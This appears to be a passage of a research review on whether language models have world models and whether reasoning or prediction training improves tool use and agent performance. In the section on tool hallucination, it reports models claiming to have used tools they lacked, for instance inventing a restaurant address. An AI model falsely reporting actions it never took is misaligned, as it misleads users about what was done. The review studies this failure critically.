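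They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Then they applied their inductive bias probe, which gives a model a small amount of data on a new task and examines how it fills in the rest. The probe works in three steps:

1. The researchers make up 100 small datasets in which every answer depends only on the true physical state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
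2. They train a separate copy of the model on each dataset and ask it for answers about other orbits.
3. They check whether orbits in similar states get similar answers across the 100 copies, as they would if the model extrapolated from the physical state.

The orbit model did badly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

In a more concrete test, the model had to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model on some true forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When the researchers gave a simple method the true physical state instead, the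 same search found Newton's law all five times.

One objection is that a model hardly needs to encode a planet's mass to predict its orbit around a much heavier sun, because that mass barely affects the orbit. The force, however, does depend on it. The experiment's design partly addresses this objection, because the model received two true forces from each test orbit, enough to work out the missing factor. The results were also nearly the same for pairs of bodies with similar masses.

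The orbits involve no actions, so predicting them doesn't test for a world model in the narrow sense. The transformer resembles Kepler more than Newton, because it predicts very well but what it learned doesn't carry over to a related question. Similarly, an agent might predict each page of a familiar booking site and still fail when the airline changes its refund rules.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves, which suggests that they had kept only as much of the board as their training required. But another result in the study suggests that they had kept more. A transformer already trained on Othello moves could learn to judge which colour had more discs, which depends on the whole board, with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. Beckmann and colleagues'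 taxi model also gave similar codes to places with the same legal moves, yet its map was accurate.

### From narrow transformers to language models

The taxi and orbit models were each trained on only one kind of data. Researchers use them because they know the true map or law and can control every training example. A frontier language model is trained on physics textbooks, city guides and many accounts of people's mistakes and their consequences. A missing map in a small route model is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model lacks one.

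The small models are more informative about the effect of training data. In the taxi study, random walks produced a far better map than efficient routes. In Othello, a network trained on random legal games likewise passed the compression and distinction tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. Text from the web may resemble the championship games, because people mostly write about sensible actions and seldom record what the alternatives would have done. If so, a language model could be good at ordinary bookings but poor at predicting the results of unusual clicks. This is a guess by analogy that nobody can test with the taxi data.

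Direct tests of language models are fewer and less decisive. Vafa and colleagues' taxi paper includes a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, which here measures whether a model accepts the same further clues after two sets of clues that leave the same seatings open. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best score, 0.53. None of these models had the long training in reasoning that is now common.

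The orbit paper includes a small test of three newer language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had to work out that the numbers were forces, because the prompt didn't mention it. If they had, a single example would have been enough, because the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant along an orbit. These models can state Newton's law when asked, so the test suggests a failure to apply it, though errors in writing out 450 values could also have contributed.

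### Pulleys and spilled stew

Robertson and Wolff tested language models' mechanical reasoning with pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people imagine machines. The models received each pulley system as code for drawing a diagram, not as an image. Mechanical advantage is the factor by which a pulley system reduces the force needed to lift a weight.

In the first study, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 pulley systems, with true values from 1 to 5. They were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Their estimates mostly rose with the number of pulleys, a useful rule of thumb that fails when a pulley only redirects the rope. In the second study, the models were shown a working system and one with the same parts scattered at random, and they picked the working one 81% of the time.

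The third study replaced the scattered parts with a system that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 51%, no better than guessing. Success on one version of a pair also didn't predict success when the two systems swapped sides, which further suggests guessing. The earlier success probably depended on spotting disorder, not on working out what happens when someone pulls the rope.

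However, these models are old, and the study didn't test people on the same code. It is hard for anyone to work out from a list of coordinates whether a rope touches a pulley, and a model that couldn't reconstruct the drawing would look the same as one that didn't understand pulleys.

Critics often treat inconsistent answers as a sign that a model is only matching patterns, which is why the comparison with people matters. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. People chose the expected answer only 71% of the time, and they tended to struggle with the same scenarios as the models.

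Irrelevant details had a large effect on people's answers. 79% of people said that coffee on the table gets colder if Ali turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% said so when the coffee was replaced with stew. Some people may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous. But inattention can't explain most of the errors, because people in a second group often made the same mistake when they saw a question again.

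The researchers also looked inside the models for the source of this pattern. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, responded mainly to the particular objects in a scenario. Others responded to its abstract structure, such as whether something is north or south of Ali. Disabling the heads that responded to objects made the models' answers much less like people's, while disabling the others had less effect.

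This weakens the inference from inconsistent answers to the absence of a world model, since people also give inconsistent answers and can still represent cause and effect when they stop to think. It doesn't show that language models have sound world models. The study even supports the claim that the models match patterns, but it reports that people do too. Stronger models were less like people, with DeepSeek-R1 choosing the expected answer 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%. The results can't show whether these two use more abstract models or just better patterns.

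### Systems built to predict

Conversely, some AI systems make good predictions but do little general reasoning. Dreamer, a family of RL agents, learns a compressed representation of its environment and a model of how each action changes it. It then trains its policy on sequences simulated with this model, so it doesn't need real trial and error for every improvement. Zidan and colleagues describe how successive versions progressed from simple control tasks to a wide range of environments.

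Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's design, learns from video by predicting representations, and a robot can use its predictions to plan. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can move through, so what it shows next depends on what the user does. Neither system can solve an AIME problem on its own, because neither produces written reasoning.

They show that predicting an environment doesn't require general reasoning and that LeCun's approach can work, but not that it is the only one that can. The Othello and taxi networks learned the dynamics of their small worlds without a separate component for modelling them, though a board or a street grid is much simpler than a kitchen.

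Comparing Dreamer with a language model can't show whether a single system uses separate mechanisms for reasoning and world modelling. Dreamer would probably be better at predicting the movements of a simulated robot, and the language model would certainly be better at mathematics, which looks like a double dissociation. But the comparison is unfair because Dreamer can't read the mathematics problems. Even a fair comparison with the same pattern of results would only rule out a single ability that explains the scores of every machine ever built, which nobody believes in. A chess program and a weather simulation also each beat the other at one task, but we can't infer from this whether a meteorologist who plays chess uses separate parts of her brain for the two.

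The general-ability view concerns systems that learn many tasks with the same weights, so to test it, researchers have to separate the competences inside one such system by changing its training or disabling parts of it. Beckmann and colleagues did this on a small scale in the taxi network. When they removed its internal compass, its turns remained legal, but it could rarely reach distant destinations. In a smaller network that they followed through training, the compass and the knowledge of legal turns developed before the ability to locate the taxi exactly. Even within navigation, competences that look like one skill from outside can develop at different times and fail separately.

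## Does training in reasoning improve tool use?

Answers to mathematics problems are much easier to score automatically than bookings on a live website, so developers could save a lot of work if training a model to reason also made it better at using tools. The view that one general ability drives reasoning, tool use and world modelling predicts this transfer, and several experiments have tested for it by comparing models before and after training.

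### One tool, many subjects

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python. They first trained it on examples, which taught it to format tool calls and follow instructions but not to reason at length. Then they applied RL on 42,000 mathematics problems. The model could write code partway through its reasoning, have an interpreter run it, and continue from the result.

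According to the abstract, the finished model generalises well to other kinds of tool use. It beat DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, but its own score on that test was slightly higher before RL. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Before RL on mathematics | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 3.3 | 80.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.1 | 60.9 |
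| Function Calling Leaderboard, version 3 | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.7 | 83.4 |

Reasoning clearly transferred from mathematics to science, although the model could use Python for the science questions too. Its ability to call other functions didn't improve, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge.

The model did get better at using Python. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can make faulty calls and still get the full reward. In an ordinary RL run on a model of this size, about 10% of the calls in successful attempts contained errors, and further training didn't reduce that share. Shang and colleagues therefore generated 32 attempts at each problem and trained on 16 of them, favouring correct attempts with few tool errors. The error rate then kept falling. The training didn't help the model call functions other than the interpreter.

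However, a model that has learned to use a tool in one subject can also use it in others. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also used RL to train models on mathematics with a Python interpreter. They then tested the models with the same interpreter on three sets of questions from other subjects, including physics, biology and business. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.7% on these questions without the interpreter, 38.7% with the interpreter but no RL, and 53.2% with the interpreter after RL on mathematics. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 51.8%, 46.6% and 62.0% in the same three conditions.

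The interpreter therefore hurt performance until the model had practised using it, and the practice helped well beyond mathematics. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning rather than better tool use, because the study didn't train a copy of the model on the same mathematics without the interpreter. The scores without RL also come from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, while the RL apparently started from the base model.

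Much of the gain may come from learning to write valid tool calls. Early in training, only about 30% of the model's output had the right format, and later all of it did. When Chen and colleagues removed their two-part reward, which scores the format of the tool calls as well as the final answer, the 7B model's score on one of the three sets dropped from 73.6% to 60.2%, about what the untrained model scored without any tool.

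These results support transfer across subjects when the tool stays the same. They don't show that a model that has learned to reason with Python will be better at using a flight search tool.

### Forecasting tool use before it appears

Reasoning scores can still help to predict how well a model will use tools. *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used published scores from 34 models to compare 42 benchmarks with T-Eval, a test of tool use. The benchmarks that correlated most strongly with T-Eval, at up to about 0.7, were mainly tests of mathematics, programming and other reasoning. Most language tests correlated less strongly, and LAMBADA, in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, was among the weakest.

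They then tried to forecast tool use in models they trained themselves. Early in training, small models' scores on mathematics and programming are too erratic to be of much use, so the forecast relied on six multiple-choice tests, mostly of reading comprehension and inference, which gave more stable results.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained six versions of a model with 1.8 billion parameters and six of a model with 7 billion. Each version used one of three ways of filtering the training data and one of two schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. They then trained every version on examples of function calls and ranked them by their scores on two tool-use tests.

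Six versions make 15 pairs. At the end of pretraining, when the models still couldn't use tools, the forecast put at most two pairs in the wrong order. After about a seventh of pretraining, it got three to five wrong, compared with an average of seven or eight for guessing. The early error count understates the forecast's accuracy, because three of the errors in each case were ties between versions that differed only in their schedule. The schedules hadn't yet diverged, so no test could have told these versions apart.

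This could help a developer choose between training recipes, but it isn't evidence that reasoning improves tool use. Better data may have improved reading, reasoning and tool use together. The versions were also very similar, with T-Eval scores for the 7B model between 56.2% and 59.5%. To test whether reasoning was responsible, researchers would have to improve it without changing the rest of the recipe.

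### Requests for a tool that isn't there

*The Reasoning Trap* does change reasoning, and it measures whether a model avoids calling tools when it shouldn't, a part of tool use that most benchmarks barely cover. Its benchmark has two tests, each with 296 requests that a model can't fulfil.

In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools and should say so. When asked to look up a restaurant's address with a particular tool, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

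In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only one tool, which can't help with the task. For example, it might have only a calculator when the user wants to know the weather. The model fails if it uses the calculator anyway or invents a weather service.

Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the responses. It counts any direct answer as a hallucination, because nobody could know the answer without the missing tool. Explaining how the user could call the tool themselves is acceptable. Two people checked every request and removed those that a model could partly answer from memory.

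The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model got better at mathematics as training went on, but it also hallucinated more often on both tests. The training involved no tools, so practice with tools can't have caused the increase in hallucination.

Here the training in reasoning made tool use worse, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Every problem in GSM8K has an answer, so the model was never rewarded for declining to give one. It may have learned to assume that an answer always exists, rather than anything specific to reasoning. Training a second copy on mathematics problems that include some unsolvable ones, and rewarding it for saying when a problem can't be solved, would help to separate these explanations.

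### Thinking before the call

*The Reasoning Trap* compares two further RL runs on Qwen2.5-7B to isolate the role of reasoning. Both used the same artificial tool-use tasks, reward function and settings. In one run the model called tools directly, and in the other it had to write out its reasoning before each call. The hallucination rates in the table are percentages, and the last column is the average reward on new tasks of the kind used in training.

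| Model | No-tool test | Distractor test | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before RL | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| RL without a reasoning step | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| RL with a reasoning step | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

The paper concludes that the increase in hallucinations is most closely associated with the reasoning step, rather than with RL in general. But with the same set-up, the run with reasoning gained 0.23 in reward and the run without it only 0.06, so the additional hallucinations could be a result of learning the training tasks more thoroughly. Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so calling a tool was always part of the right response.

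A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Without the reasoning step, the hallucination rate on the no-tool test rose by 6.6 points for a gain of 0.06 in reward. At the same rate, the reasoning model's gain of 0.23 would add about 25 points, for a total of 60%, but its actual rate was 90.2%. This calculation assumes a linear relationship, which there is no particular reason to expect. A better comparison would use the reasoning model from the point in training when its reward was also 0.28.

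The 100% on the distractor test also calls for caution, because the instructions in that test tell the model to think first and then call functions if needed, much as in training. The rise to 90.2% on the no-tool test is harder to attribute to the instructions, since they tell the model only that it is a helpful assistant.

The run with reasoning did make the model better at using tools that exist. Its score on multi-turn tasks from the Function Calling Leaderboard rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, though the paper gives no such score for the run without reasoning. Its instruction-following scores fell only slightly, from 62.4% to 59.8% on one test and from 60.8% to 59.4% on another, so a general decline in following instructions can't account for the hallucinations.

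This is a double dissociation within tool use, since the trained model is better at calling tools when they are needed and the original is better at not calling them when they aren't. But both results could occur simply because training made the model call tools more readily. Suppose a model calls a tool whenever it estimates a chance above 70% that the call will help. If training lowers this threshold to 30%, the model will make more useful calls and more useless ones, even though it judges when a tool would help no less accurately. To distinguish a lower threshold from worse judgement, researchers would have to test the model on a mix of possible and impossible requests and measure how well it tells them apart.

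### A smaller effect in most newer models

The jump to a 90.2% hallucination rate comes from a small model that was already quite unreliable. *The Reasoning Trap* also compares hallucination rates, in per cent, for ordinary and reasoning versions of other models.

| Models compared | No-tool test | Distractor test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
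| Qwen3-4B, instruct and thinking versions | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct and thinking versions | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, instruct and thinking versions | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

Every rate goes up, as do both rates for an eighth pair based on Llama 3.1, and this consistency is more persuasive than any single row. On the no-tool test, the increases are small for most of the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B's rise from 4.1% to 5.4%, for example, means 16 hallucinations instead of 12, which could easily be chance. But the same model did much worse with a distractor, and the thinking version of Qwen3-4B was more than eight times as likely as its partner to invent a missing tool.

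Comparisons with thinking on and off use the same weights, so any difference arises while the model is answering. The other pairs differ in their training, and perhaps not only in how much of it concerned reasoning. All the models date from before 2026. Kimi K2 had the lowest rates even with thinking, so developers may be getting this problem under control. But its thinking version still failed about one distractor request in five, so we can't assume that today's best agents have solved it.

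### Teaching a model to decline

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to use tools it doesn't have. This instruction reduced the 7B reasoning model's hallucination rate on the no-tool test only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. When the necessary tool was missing, the preferred response stated this. When the tool was available, the preferred response called it correctly, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The hallucination rate fell to 55.8% on the no-tool test and 71.4% on the distractor test, but the reward on the original tasks dropped from 0.45 to 0.34.

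Two remedies tried on one small model are too little evidence to call this trade-off unavoidable, as the paper does. The corrected model was still better at the tasks than before any RL, when its reward was 0.22, but it also hallucinated more often than it did then. The study did not try including impossible requests in the RL itself, which would let the model earn reward for declining them while it learned to reason.

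The researchers also looked for the cause in the model's internal activations. After RL on school mathematics, these had changed little on mathematics problems but considerably on requests for tools, which could mean that the training had damaged the processing of such requests. In the model trained on tool tasks, activations had changed by similar amounts on tool requests and on mathematics, so tool use doesn't seem to be especially fragile. A simple classifier could use activations to tell correct responses from hallucinated ones about 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The signal is real but weak, and the researchers don't claim to have found the cause.

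### Six versions of one model

Training could also make reasoning and tool use compete for the same weights. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the next-state tests, tested for this in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*. Their models answer factual questions by thinking, searching Wikipedia, and thinking again about the results.

In RL, every token the model writes contributes to the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Li and colleagues separated search query tokens from reasoning tokens. They could then train a model on only its reasoning or only its queries by multiplying the other kind's contribution by zero, which they call masking.

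This gave them four models: an untrained base model, one trained on reasoning, one trained on queries and one trained on both. They made two more variants by combining models at test time. In one, the base model did the reasoning and the query-trained model wrote the searches. In the other, the reasoning-trained model did the reasoning and the base model wrote the searches.

Each variant answered every question 50 times. If a variant is right with probability *s*, its log-odds are *z* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The method, called capability effect attribution, treats the log-odds as a sum of effects. Let *b* be the starting level of the base model, *t* the effect of training on queries, *r* the effect of training on reasoning, and *i* whatever is left over when a model is trained on both:

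- *z*(base) = *b*
- *z*(tool) = *b* + *t*
- *z*(reasoning) = *b* + *r*
- *z*(joint) = *b* + *t* + *r* + *i*

Subtracting the second and third lines from the fourth and adding the first leaves only the interaction term:

*i* = *z*(joint) − *z*(tool) − *z*(reasoning) + *z*(base)

Li and colleagues use the two combined variants, which don't appear in this formula, to divide *t* and *r* into two parts each. One part remains when the trained model writes only its own kind of token, and the other depends on having one set of weights for everything.

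They solved the equations separately for each question and found that *i* was negative for most questions, which they call interference. This held for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and several sets of questions.

### What a negative interaction means

Suppose the joint model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the tool-trained model 50%, the reasoning-trained model 60% and the base model 30%. The log-odds are 0.85, 0, 0.41 and −0.85. The interaction is 0.85 − 0 − 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.41, which is negative even though the joint model is the most accurate of the four.

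If the two gains had added up in full, the joint model would have had log-odds of 1.25, or an accuracy of 78%, but it reached only 70%. This is a negative interaction, meaning that the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. It can happen without either kind of training harming the other. The joint model still did better than the model trained on reasoning alone, which scored 60%.

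Easy questions can produce a very negative interaction term even when joint training works perfectly. Suppose the base model gets a question right half the time and all three trained models always get it right. Log-odds are infinite at 100%, so the calculation has to use a slightly lower figure, such as 99%, which gives 4.6. The interaction is then 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6 + 0 = −4.6. It is this negative only because the joint model had no room to improve on the other two, but it could be mistaken for severe interference. Li and colleagues report that the negative terms are concentrated on high-accuracy questions that either skill can solve alone, as one would expect if the gains overlap.

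The sign of the interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the base model scores 10%, each specialised model 30% and the joint model 60%. The joint model gains 50 percentage points, more than the sum of the specialised models' gains (20 each), so the two kinds of training seem to reinforce each other. On the log-odds scale, the joint model's gain is slightly less than the sum of the other two, and the interaction is −0.10.

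Xu and Wang (2026) give an ordinary example of such an overlap in *Learning to Use Tools*. They trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Before RL, the model solved 26.4% of new puzzles at the first attempt without a calculator, and a version trained to use one solved 35.8%. RL raised these figures to 50.6% and 56.6%.

The same formula, applied to the calculator and RL, gives an interaction of about −0.20. The calculator added 9.4 percentage points before RL and 6.0 after it, probably because RL had already removed some of the arithmetic mistakes that a calculator would have caught. The model with both is still clearly the best, and we don't need to assume that reasoning and tool use competed for its weights.

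### Gradients at right angles

Li and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the gradients. For each question, they generated 16 attempts and calculated separate gradients for the reasoning tokens and the query tokens. Gradients for the same kind of token pointed in similar directions across attempts, but the reasoning and query gradients were nearly at right angles to each other. They conclude that adding the two together pushes the model in a compromise direction that suits neither skill.

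Right angles between the gradients are weaker evidence of conflict than this suggests. Suppose the optimiser takes a small step of size *η* along the sum of the reasoning gradient *g*₁ and the query gradient *g*₂. The reasoning objective then improves by approximately *η*(*g*₁·*g*₁ + *g*₁·*g*₂). If the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, *g*₁·*g*₂ is positive and training one skill helps the other. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, *g*₁·*g*₂ is negative and the two skills conflict. At exactly 90 degrees it is zero, so the query part of the step neither helps nor hurts reasoning.

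The skills can still compete if each training step has a limited length. When two gradients are equally long and at right angles, a step of fixed length along their sum gives each skill about 71% of the progress it would have made alone. Effects too small to matter in one step may also add up over many steps. But the angles are at least as much evidence against strong transfer as they are evidence of interference. Training these models to reason seems to do little directly to improve how they write searches, which fits the flat function-calling score in *rStar2-Agent*.

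### Separate adapters

These models do better when reasoning and tool use don't share trainable weights, which is a more convincing sign that the two skills compete. Li and colleagues froze the original model and added two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One adapter is active while the model reasons and the other while it writes a query, so each kind of token trains only its own adapter. The table shows average accuracy (%) on seven question sets, or four for Qwen3-14B.

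| Model | Joint training | Separate adapters | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 30.3 | 40.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 33.6 | 39.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0 | 41.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 39.6 | 42.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 44.3 | 46.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 48.0 | 49.7 | 1.7 |

A single adapter of the same total size did about as well as ordinary joint training, so using adapters doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Two separate models, one for each skill, did about as well as the two adapters. The separation also seems to help both skills. When both systems had the same search results, the one with separate adapters answered more accurately. Its own searches also found the right information more often. On a different task, writing database queries, separate adapters raised the average from 71.6% to 73.1%.

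Sharing weights therefore lowers performance, but the loss shrinks as models get larger and better. For Qwen3-14B, the only model tested with three repeated runs, the gain from separating the weights was often not much larger on individual question sets than the variation between runs. The loss may be negligible in a frontier model, which has far more capacity, but results from models of this size can't establish that. Even among the small models, the jointly trained version usually beat methods that didn't use this training. Jointly trained Qwen2.5-3B (instruct) averaged 33.6%, compared with 27.0% for a model that was only given search results with the question.

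The labels "reasoning" and "tool use" are also imprecise here, because the reasoning adapter handles deciding whether to search and interpreting the results, which most people would consider part of tool use. The tool-use adapter only writes the query once the model has decided to search. This may be why the 3B model answered 44.8% of one set of questions with only the reasoning adapter switched on, almost as many as with both. With only the tool-use adapter, it answered 37.2%.

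The same division matters for tool hallucination, because a model invents a tool when it decides to make a call, and in this design the reasoning adapter controls that decision. Keeping the two sets of weights separate might therefore not help a model abstain. Li and colleagues always gave their models a working tool, so their results don't test this. Running the no-tool test on such a model, with one adapter switched off at a time, would show whether it invents tools because it learned to reason or because it learned to write the calls.

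## Does predicting the environment better lead to acting better?

Training a model to predict its environment seems more likely to help it act than training it to reason, which doesn't reliably make it better at using tools. An agent that can foresee what a button does can avoid pressing the wrong one. Researchers have tested whether better prediction helps by improving a model's predictions and then measuring how many tasks it completes.

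### Good predictors that act badly

Language models can often learn how a text environment works from a few examples. In next-state tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 57% of next states exactly in SciWorld, the simulated science laboratory, and 73% after seeing three examples. It did worse in the online shop WebShop, where no model got above 66% with examples. In StableToolBench, where a model has to predict what a software tool will return, no model predicted any response exactly.

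Training on recorded interactions helped in every environment and raised exact match on StableToolBench from zero to 49%. In the structured environments, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded sessions. It kept rising until about 70,000 on WebShop and was still rising at 160,000 on StableToolBench.

The same seven models also acted as agents. The table gives their exact-match scores with three examples and the share of tasks they completed, in per cent.

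| Model | SciWorld: predictions | SciWorld: tasks | WebShop: predictions | WebShop: tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.3 | 12.6 | 61.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 35.0 | 64.6 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 50.1 | 36.8 | 62.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.6 | 43.4 | 64.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5 | 49.4 | 68.2 | 65.9 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2 | 56.0 | 66.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.1 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 61.0 |

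The rank correlation between how well the models predicted the environment and how well they acted in it is about 0.2 in SciWorld and 0.1 on WebShop. Claude was the worst predictor on WebShop but the best agent. In SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini predicted better than GPT-5 but completed less than a fifth as many tasks. This mismatch remained after the models had seen three examples, while a similar one in the household environment disappeared.

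Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation, and exact match still penalises unfamiliar wording. GPT-5 scored only 13% in SciWorld without examples, so three examples may not have been enough for it to learn the format. Still, these prediction scores would not have identified the best agent.

### Plans made in a predicted world

Plans made inside a world model don't always work in the real environment. The consistency ratio, which measures how well they carry over, was 0.91 in SciWorld with the trained Qwen model as the simulator. It was much lower on WebShop, mostly because the simulator had to make up the search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Apparently, the simulator could predict how the shop's pages worked but lacked information about the shop's products.

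The ratio also depends on which agents' behaviour the simulator has learned from. After training on 4,000 SciWorld sessions by GPT-4o, the simulator had a ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, which makes moves that GPT-4o seldom makes. The ratio was 0.81 when the same number of sessions came from four different agents. GPT-4o-mini completes few SciWorld tasks, so both ratios are based on a small number of successes.

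Simulation should help most before an action the agent can't undo. A WebShop task ends as soon as the agent buys something, so Li and colleagues had the agent simulate each purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With at most two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%. With up to 50 checks, the rates fell to 25.6% and 51.5%. The researchers suggest that repeated checks change the agent's history and push its behaviour away from what the simulator has learned.

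All seven models improved with two checks, though a gain of one or two points could be due to chance. A rejected purchase also gives the agent more time to shop. Rejecting purchases at random would show how much of the improvement comes from that extra time.

### A plan, a prediction, or both

The clearest attempt to separate planning from prediction uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small language models in three stages:

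1. The model plays the game. Before each set of moves, it describes the board, plans, and predicts what the board will look like afterwards.
2. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true boards, then train the model on the corrected text.
3. They apply RL, with a reward for solving puzzles.

In the ablation, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 25.6% of puzzles on the first attempt when it wrote only a plan, 28.9% when it wrote only a prediction, and 36.3% when it wrote both. Planning and prediction therefore each seem to add something the other doesn't.

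However, the plan-only model skipped the second stage, so it differed from the others in training as well as in what it wrote. A further experiment partly answers this objection, because the second stage brought no improvement when the researchers excluded the boards from the training objective. The study reports single runs, so the gap between 25.6% and 28.9% may be due to chance.

The content of the predictions matters, because training the model on false predictions worked worse than skipping prediction training. The full version of the method, which also gives the model the coordinates of every piece, reached a success rate of 59.8%. The rate fell to 39.2% when the second stage used the model's own guesses instead of the true boards, while RL with coordinates but no prediction training reached 52.7%.

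Those figures also help separate the effect of state representation from that of world modelling. Adding coordinates to ordinary RL raised success on Sokoban by 27 points, and prediction training added only seven more. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole, coordinates raised success from 22.1% to 27.6%, and prediction training raised it to 70.9%. Sokoban seems to have been hard mainly because the model couldn't read the board, and FrozenLake because it couldn't predict where its moves would lead. The separation is imperfect because prediction training also teaches the model to describe the current board.

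Prediction training didn't help straight away. On Sokoban, all four models tested solved fewer puzzles just after the second stage than before it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 15.7% to 8.3%, and rose to 59.8% only after RL. Its predictions also improved during RL, from 32% correct to about 47%, so it ended up solving most puzzles even though more than half of its predictions were wrong. The gains from training on Sokoban did not carry over to FrozenLake, where the model did no better than the untrained model.

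### Rewarding correct predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) applies RL to the predictions themselves. A model reasons about an action, predicts the next state, and earns a reward if the prediction is close enough to the actual one. For most states, a separate program measures closeness by meaning, so the model isn't penalised for different wording. The same model then acts as the agent.

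Its predictions got much better. Human judges, who didn't know which model had written each prediction, accepted 11% of the household predictions before training and 67% after. On τ²-bench, the customer-service test, they accepted 13% before and 61% after. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | ALFWorld (household) | τ²-bench (service desk) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
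| RL on the format of predictions only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Supervised copying of true next states | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RL on predictions | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| RL on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| RL on predictions, then on task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The second row is a good control. That model saw the same data for the same amount of training, but its reward didn't depend on whether the predictions were right, and it hardly improved. Correct prediction therefore caused most of the gain. The gain in action was much smaller than the gain in prediction, though, and in the household a direct reward for success worked far better. (Absolute scores depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5 completed 49% of the household tasks in this study and 91% in Li and colleagues'.)

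The supervised model gave the strangest result. Similar training by Li and colleagues produced almost perfect predictions in the same household environment, but here it left the agent almost unable to complete tasks. The model had learned to answer without reasoning first, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by ten points. The damage was easy to reverse, since RL on task success afterwards raised the agent's success rate to 80.4%. A developer who looked only at prediction accuracy might not have noticed any damage.

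RL on predictions also improved tool use. The share of invalid tool calls on τ²-bench, including calls to tools that don't exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. Reasoning scores didn't improve. They stayed the same for both models on a set of competition mathematics problems, at 75.4% and 92.8%, and fell slightly on graduate-level science. Gains in world modelling and tool use without a gain in reasoning are hard to reconcile with the view that improving one ability improves them all.

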